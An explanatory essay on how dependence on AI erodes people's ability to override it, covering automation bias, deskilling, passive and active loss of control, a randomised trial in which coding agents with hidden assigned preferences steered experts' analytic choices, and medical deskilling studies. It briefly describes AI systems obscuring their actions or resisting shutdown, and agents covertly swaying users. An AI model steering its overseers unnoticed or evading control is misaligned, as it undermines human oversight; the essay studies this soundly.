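# How reliance on AI can remove people's ability to override it

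## What losing the ability to override means

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and require a person to approve it before it takes effect. This assumes that the person could say no. A loan officer at a small bank, for example, might once have read applicants' accounts herself and decided whom to lend to. Now software reads the accounts and recommends a decision, and she signs it. The bank's rules still allow her to reject any recommendation, but she has not worked through a set of accounts in years, and the bank has let go the colleagues who did that work with her. Her manager asks for written reasons only when she rejects a recommendation. When the software recommends refusing a loan to a business that she vaguely thinks is sound, she signs the refusal.

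Overriding a recommendation means rejecting or changing it and having that decision take effect. The loan officer still has the right to do this, and the bank still requires her formal approval on every file, but she has mostly lost the ability. That ability has three parts: the expertise to tell when a recommendation is wrong; a fallback, meaning a way of doing the task without the AI that still works when needed; and institutional room, meaning the time, authority, incentives and protection that let a person inside an organisation disagree.

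Each part can fail while she keeps signing. Her expertise has faded, so she has a feeling about the business but no argument to support it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fallback failed at Klarna, a financial technology firm. In 2024 Klarna reported that an OpenAI-built assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring and its workforce shrank. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the company had gone too far and started hiring people again. Klarna's managers could reject the AI throughout, but for a while they did not have enough people to do the work instead. They could recruit replacements fairly quickly, but a hospital short of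 experienced specialists could not.

Institutional room is harder to observe. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had reportedly helped to write. Many South Koreans took it as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement, and the chief executive lost his job. According to press reports that Chin and colleagues cite, seven people approved the promotion in a four-stage process, some without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without resubmitting it for approval. Recognising the date took no special expertise. The reports do not explain whether people signed unread files because of time pressure, habit or a belief that someone else had looked, so the case is better evidence of approval without review than of any particular cause.

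Having one of the three parts does not make up for lacking another. A skilled reviewer with no fallback can see that an answer is wrong but have nothing to replace it with, and a good fallback goes unused if nobody can tell when it is needed. Agreement with the AI is not in itself a sign of trouble. If the bank's software is usually right, deference (adopting the AI's position because the AI holds it) will usually give the right answer too. Losing the ability to override the software matters only when the software is wrong.

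### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is one of two well-known tendencies that weaken people's ability to override AI. It is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that it predates AI. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its bad advice. They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they already viewed AI favourably.

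The finding about effort matters most here, because an organisation decides how much effort disagreeing takes. A bank that requires staff to give written reasons for rejecting an AI's recommendation, but not for approving it, similarly makes disagreeing take more effort. It is less clear how far the result applies to professionals. Annotators have little at stake, and Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

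Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have given people practice. Giving a reviewer a reason to look for errors may be enough to counter automation bias, because she is still able to find them, but it isn't enough if she is deskilled and would miss them anyway. Automation bias can also lead to deskilling, since people lose practice each time they skip a check.

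People can perform worse soon after losing AI help. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. In the fractions test, they solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems, so part of the gap may be due to surprise or reduced persistence. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that performance drops when help is removed than that people had forgotten how to do fractions.

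### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervisors lose their skills. It is about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Operators had learned the skills needed to take over by running the plant, so they lost those skills once the machine ran it instead.

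Bainbridge argued that operators' skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may have become a novice again. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

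Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing how it responds. Classroom teaching alone does not replace that experience. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on those supervisors' old skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly step in for a machine has no time to do so.

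Even with practice, the operator supervising a computer would have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Designers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to judge its decisions.

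Only part of this applies to someone who reviews AI recommendations at a desk. The paper relies on studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Those studies fit a control room better than an office where new files arrive all day. The argument about knowledge applies more easily. A loan officer who only approves recommendations never makes a judgement of her own, so she never finds out whether it would have been right.

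Better machines do not remove the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment written three decades after Bainbridge described those ironies, found that they persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge had given a reason to expect this. The most successful automated systems seldom need anyone to intervene, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most expensive training.

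### Passive and active loss of control

AI safety researchers treat this kind of lapse, when it affects important decisions, as one form of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss of control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

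There are two routes to that outcome. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them in any meaningful way. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check, or people may trust the systems strongly and not be required to check them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research on automation bias as one reason for concern about the passive route.

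The loan officer's case is the passive kind, since her software does nothing to prevent an override. It differs slightly from the description above because her bank requires a check. A lack of oversight is harder to detect when a signature is required, because the signed files look the same whether or not she reviewed them.

Passive loss of control has had much less attention. The 2025 edition said that it had received "particularly limited study" and spent most of the chapter on the active kind. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limit the loss of control chapter to active scenarios, and a footnote directs readers interested in something like the passive kind to a chapter on human autonomy. That chapter covers automation bias, declining skills and emotional dependence on chatbots. It reports an argument that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI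 in critical sectors, and that individual losses could add up to wider social effects. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and says that methods to detect or measure them are lacking.

The caution is fair, but dividing the subject this way leaves a gap. One chapter is mainly about what AI systems might do, and the other is mainly about what happens to individual users. A company that can no longer do a task without its AI does not fit well in either, although its condition is easier to study than the fate of society.

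Other recent work also tends to focus on what the AI does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only active loss of control that no human intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects competing definitions, including one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's definition refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is broad enough to include people who have forgotten how. But the possible sources it lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all concern the model's goals and behaviour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched AI research and other safety-critical industries for a common definition that people could act on, but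 did not find adequate support for one.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most of these definitions concern whether people still control the AI, but Chin and colleagues focus on whether people still control the things they care about. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world. They exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control either, because chance is not reliable.

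Control in this sense has four requirements. The bank, for example, must be able to set goals, such as lending to sound businesses, and revise them when circumstances change. It needs a working control loop in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. It also needs enough capacity to deal with the disturbances its environment produces, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". Finally, the goals of its parts, including staff and software, must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

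Within the requirement of variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A heating system might be powerful enough for a blizzard but still leave the room cold because someone has set it never to run at full power. The same distinction applies to losing the ability to override. Deskilling and the loss of a fallback reduce what an organisation can do. When the institution doesn't give people room to override, they keep the skill but can't use it, which is in principle easier to fix.

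Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Klarna became less able to provide the customer service it wanted, but its assistant had not taken over that work in pursuit of an aim of its own. Courts face a similar risk from AI-generated evidence, which is easy to fake and hard to verify. Enough of it could overwhelm a court's ability to establish facts, even if no AI system held any power over the court. Several organisations can also lose control together. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A failure at one of them could deprive many firms of the same capacity on the same day, and nobody would control what those firms had lost. Measures that only restrain the AI would not help in any of these cases.

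Under such a broad definition, loss of control is common. A broken thermostat counts, and so does a truck that skids on a wet road and recovers. This is a problem because the term is now used in law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. If reporting followed the broad definition, serious incidents would be hard to find among the trivial ones.

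Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. They argue that losing control is often harmless or recoverable, and that any claim about it has to specify who lost control and at what level. A loss at a low level may stay there or spread upwards. The Titanic, for example, could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but it sank because the iceberg ruptured five. They place gradual disempowerment, in which many local delegations erode humanity's control as a whole, at the highest level.

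The reply works, but it means accepting that the definition cannot rank losses by itself. The definition helps identify how control fails, but deciding which failures deserve alarm also requires something like the two scales that Chin and colleagues credit to earlier work, severity and persistence. On those scales, the loan officer's faded skill would be a small loss at a bank where others could still read a set of accounts. It is a larger loss at her bank, which would have to train or hire someone before anyone there could disagree with the software.

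## Analysts who followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

The loan officer gradually lost her ability to override the AI, as her skill faded and her bank left little room for disagreement. People who still have the skill may not use it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what) a dataset and Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code from written instructions, and asked them for a policy recommendation.

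The trial was about judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one answer and the choice depends on the priorities and assumptions of whoever makes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

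### The task and the coin flips

The task concerned Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service for its members. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The board would judge the service by whether it raised farm productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four decisions to reach an estimate, each between two defensible options.

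One choice was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. A service that helped farmers spend less without growing more would look useful only on the second measure. Another choice was between two methods. Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms' productivity changed after they enrolled with how much other farms' productivity changed over the same period. The alternative was to compare the two groups' productivity directly and adjust statistically for other differences between them. The analyst also had to decide whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. Each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

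A virtual coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. The researchers call this preference the agent's lean. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted the lean. Participants did not know about the lean. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that none of them suspected it.

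### Measuring deference without a right answer

Studies of overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not do that, because neither option was wrong. Agreement with the agent would also have been weak evidence of reliance, because an analyst and an agent may each have good reasons to choose difference-in-differences.

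The coin flip removes that explanation. Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent recommended. Half the analysts get an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 70% of them agree with it. The other half get an agent that favours the other measure, and 30% of them agree. Overall agreement is 50%, and it would be 50% however popular each option was. If agreement is higher than that by more than chance could produce, the excess comes from the agent.

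Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. 新智元 reports 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for weighting, 82% for the method and 81% for which farms to cover. The researchers' main estimate was that participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. This is consistent with the first result, since 72 is the difference between the 86% of choices that followed the agent and the 14% that went against it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the random assignment determined about 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the rest the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

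In 38 of about 200 decisions, the analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. Tamkin described one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

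### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cut-off. They also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, and estimated that effect at 23 points (p = 0.110). A sample of 50 is too small to establish effects of this size or to rule them out.

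The researchers think there was little left to judge by that stage, because the recommendation mostly depended on whether the estimate cleared the board's threshold. The agent had already influenced the estimate through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The result needs to be replicated with more people to pin down the exact figure, but it suggests that someone who accepted the earlier decisions and thought hard only about the final recommendation would have started thinking too late. A real board in this position would have received advice that depended heavily on random preferences, and checking every line of code might not have revealed this.

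### Persuasion or going along

After the task, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen each option. Participants could not look back at their conversations with the agent, but they recalled most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 新智元 reports that this includes 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. Participants who followed all of the agent's preferences were about as confident in their conclusions as those who went against at least one (71 and 73 out of 100).

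Analysts who left the AI agent out of their explanations may still have known that it influenced them. The survey asked for reasons, and a person who finds a reason convincing can give it without saying where it came from. But professionals can also be wrong about what swayed them. The Transmitter describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as the undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

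The trial cannot show whether analysts were persuaded by the agent's argument or accepted its suggestion because it sounded competent and the work had to get done. The agent stated a preference and argued for it at the same time, so both kinds of analyst would have made the same choice. Analysts who had only gone along could also have repeated the agent's argument when asked for a reason in the survey. An experiment could distinguish the two by having some agents state a preference without arguing for it.

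There are signs of both. The repeated arguments fit persuasion, but according to KIberblick, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions, which looks more like going along. Even participants who were persuaded heard mainly one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 77% of decisions it gave its view before the participant had taken one. An analyst who found the case for yield per hectare convincing might have found the case for the other measure just as convincing if the agent had been randomly assigned to prefer it.

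### How far the result extends

Fifty participants are enough to establish an effect this large on this task. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes registration a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. Such choices seem unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, though. They would matter more for a borderline result like the one on the final recommendation, which the researchers reported as not statistically significant.

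It is harder to know what would happen elsewhere, because the trial used a single task with synthetic data, and participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. An agronomist might have had firm views about yield per hectare, and a consultant who had to defend the report to a real board might have asked for more alternatives. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, notes that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but the trial had so few participants that it could have missed all but large differences between them. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show whether a confident colleague would have influenced participants less.

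The agent also had explicit instructions to take a side, unlike most agents. But when the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents may therefore have preferences too, and the same ones could influence many users. The researchers assigned preferences by coin flip, but whoever writes an agent's hidden instructions could choose them deliberately.

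Using the agent also seems to have helped. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and reviewers assessed both groups' work without knowing which was which. They found serious flaws in the method or code of six of the 11 analyses done without AI, and three of the 50 done with Claude Code. The median analyst took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. If so, the comparison was not randomised, and the groups may have differed in skill or motivation to begin with. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in serious flaws, but it is unclear how much of it the agent caused.

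Even with that doubt, banning the agent looks like a poor solution, because it would protect analysts from the agent's influence at the risk of more invalid results. These 11 analysts had passed a test in causal inference but did not do the job reliably, so an employer may not be able to count on similar analysts to take over if the AI became unavailable.

### Whether experts check more

A smaller study from the same month gives a more favourable picture of expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked with GitHub Copilot, another coding agent.

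As the instructions stated, the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent tended to build this measure from certain variables and then predict it using those same variables. The resulting model appeared to be at least 90% accurate, but it had only reproduced the measure's definition and provided no evidence about who would leave.

So this task, unlike the Greenfields one, had an error to find. Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data and steered the agent's method. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and skimmed the output. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. All four people who gave the agent critical guidance at the review stage were experts.

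Even among the eight experts, three scored zero on the same questions. One expert, who had handed the whole task to several agents and understood little of the result, explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code". Of the 15 models that participants built, 11 had the circular flaw, and none of their builders, including four experts, noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the problem.

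People who kept more of the decision-making for themselves tended to understand the result much better (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they also finished less. The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. The company had previously given job applicants several days for this task, so the time limit made it unusually hard to work carefully and still finish. People who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their results, although graders found those results no better. Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 delegated more than they had said they normally would, and none delegated less.

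Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. Their 20 participants all came from one company and rated their own expertise, and having to think aloud in front of a researcher may have made some of them more careful than usual.

The two studies are compatible. Everyone in the Anthropic trial had passed a test in causal inference, so the lack of clear differences among them does not mean that expertise never helps. The designers and data scientists in the smaller study differed much more in expertise. The tasks also required different things of reviewers. Expertise helps someone spot a mistake, but as KIberblick points out, someone who only looks for errors will not catch a one-sided judgement call, because the decision is not wrong. The reviewer has to notice that the agent made a choice, think of the alternative and decide which suits the purpose.

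### Proposed remedies

Herdağdelen and colleagues conclude that people will need ways to measure deference and help experts recognise it if human judgement is to remain a meaningful check. They propose that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work and having analysts state their assumptions. The trial did not test these ideas directly, because every agent in it took a side.

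Asking for the analyst's view first may not be enough, since 60% of those who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Having the agent argue for both options addresses the problem more directly, although it could still argue one side better. Asking an agent to check its own work looks less promising. Two novices in the think-aloud study did this and completed every part of the task, but neither noticed the flaw in their model.

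Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends standing instructions that make the agent point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. This would be quite practical for Greenfields, because four decisions with two options each make 16 versions of the analysis, and a coding agent could run them all. If the advisory service cleared the threshold in 15 of them, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If it cleared the threshold in eight, the board would learn that the answer depended on choices, such as how to define productivity, that the board could then make itself.

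Organisations often treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement. The researchers suggest that teams identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. That time may be hard to protect, because the people in the think-aloud study who best understood their work finished less than half as much of it as the others. A manager who saw only the finished portions would probably have preferred the others.

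## Doctors whose AI is withdrawn or starts to fail

The analysts in the Greenfields trial had a working agent throughout, but doctors can't count on having one. A cyberattack or a software fault can shut down a hospital's AI in the middle of a clinic, or the AI can keep running while its answers get worse. In both cases the doctor has to be able to do the task alone, and in the second she also has to notice that the AI is failing. Researchers have studied the loss of unaided skill mostly in colonoscopy, and a trial from November 2026 used heart sounds to study whether doctors notice a failing AI.

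### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. She removes any adenomas, the kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and marks suspicious areas on the screen. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But older people and men tend to have more adenomas, so comparing rates from two periods is only fair if the patients are similar.

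*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to examine how doctors who regularly work with AI perform without it. Four Polish centres installed detection software at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the AI-off days in the following three months with those from the three months before installation. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

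Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the whole fall, the doctors found no adenoma in about one in 17 of these later patients when they would have found one a few months earlier.

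The doctors could see when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use had made them less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes around the image less when they had detection software. Someone used to waiting for the software to mark something might still search less actively when it is off.

### Other explanations for the fall

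A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, and a lot changed during this study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time per patient. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap because inspection time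 could considerably affect the detection rate.

The patients also differed between the two periods. More of them were men in the second period, which should have raised the rate, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. But they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Some of the fall may also have been regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, at 12.1 percentage points.

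Switching the software on and off by date does not solve this. It makes AI days comparable with non-AI days in the same months, but the main result compares non-AI days with a period before the switching began.

The results from the AI days make the fall harder to interpret. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the software on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that detection software adds about eight percentage points, so doctors who had kept their old skill and saw similar patients might have been expected to reach the mid-thirties. The data fit two explanations. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up for only part of the loss. Or the patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, whether or not the software was on, in which case the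 doctors may not have lost any skill.

Budzyń and colleagues go further and use the same figures to suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without AI, the comparison group would have performed below its normal level. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

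It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could have missed a moderate decline.

Osmani also questions whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The difference affects what a hospital should do, since a habit may be much easier to correct than a lost skill.

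### Norway, Japan and doctors trained with AI

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and took the software away completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists worked in three phases, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers classed the seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies as inexperienced and the six who had done more as experienced. The percentages below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as recorded in the national endoscopy registry.

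| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. After it was removed, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. Doctors who found fewer polyps did a smaller share of the colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors did no better with the software and did not clearly get worse without it. Three of them did worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better.

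This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about five points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The software had not changed what they found, so it had probably not taken over much of their searching, and they may have had little skill to lose by using it. Pedersen and colleagues also report that some doctors were annoyed by its sounds and false alarms. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

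Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once the software is gone. Yuichi Mori co-authored both the Polish study, whose result is the most worrying, and the Norwegian study, whose result is one of the more comforting. The studies also used different measures, which could matter. If doctors who rely on AI mainly start to miss very small adenomas, counting only polyps of 5 mm or more would not reveal it.

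In a Japanese study, doctors continued to work both with and without the software for three years, so timing does not explain the results. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of 25% or more kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this as welcome evidence of learning, but notes that the study took place at a single centre and its team included developers of the software.

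A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), uses the Japanese data to question the measure itself. It points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software, and cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the software's markers draw attention to trivial lesions at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers matched the patients statistically but did not randomise them, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. Still, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding the most dangerous lesions.

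In the one direct comparison, doctors who had trained with AI had a higher detection rate when working without it than doctors who had trained without it. The opposite might be expected, because doctors who learn with AI from the start may never develop the skill to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies alone, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors had an average detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have taken about a minute longer over each inspection, although more than a third of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI-trained doctors learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during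 training.

That is nearly the opposite of what Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened in Poland, but both could be true. A marker can teach a trainee to spot something she was about to miss, while a veteran who already knows what an adenoma looks like has less to learn from it and may rely on it for part of the search. The study's statistics look precise because it has 6,000 patients, but it has only six doctors, three with each kind of training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good doctor in a group of three could account for a five-point gap.

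### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

Endoscopists know when their software is off, but doctors may not be told when an AI starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this second situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each of their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for every recording. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

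The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it would deteriorate. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The sequence of tasks included no feedback on whether an answer was correct, so participants had to work out from the sounds and displays that the AI was failing.

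Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the two blocks between, when the AI was right 60% and then 50% of the time, their final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided answers that half of them gave before seeing each recommendation. Those unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so participants could still do the task, but the AI's recommendations led them to abandon correct answers.

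The last block also gives an unusually clear measure of how often participants overrode the AI. Every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. Participants rejected 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. Random guessing would have produced the correct answer about half the time.

Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported this. Many people had evidently overridden individual recommendations without concluding that the AI was failing. Participants' trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount, but earlier. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation became less confident even in that first answer,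 although it was no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

That was not foolish, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right about six times out of seven, so she should usually give way. But she should change her mind if they disagree too often. She would expect to disagree with an AI that good on about two in every ten recordings. If the AI were always wrong, she would disagree with it whenever she was right, or about eight times in ten. A doctor who considers each case separately can make a sensible decision every time and never notice this pattern.

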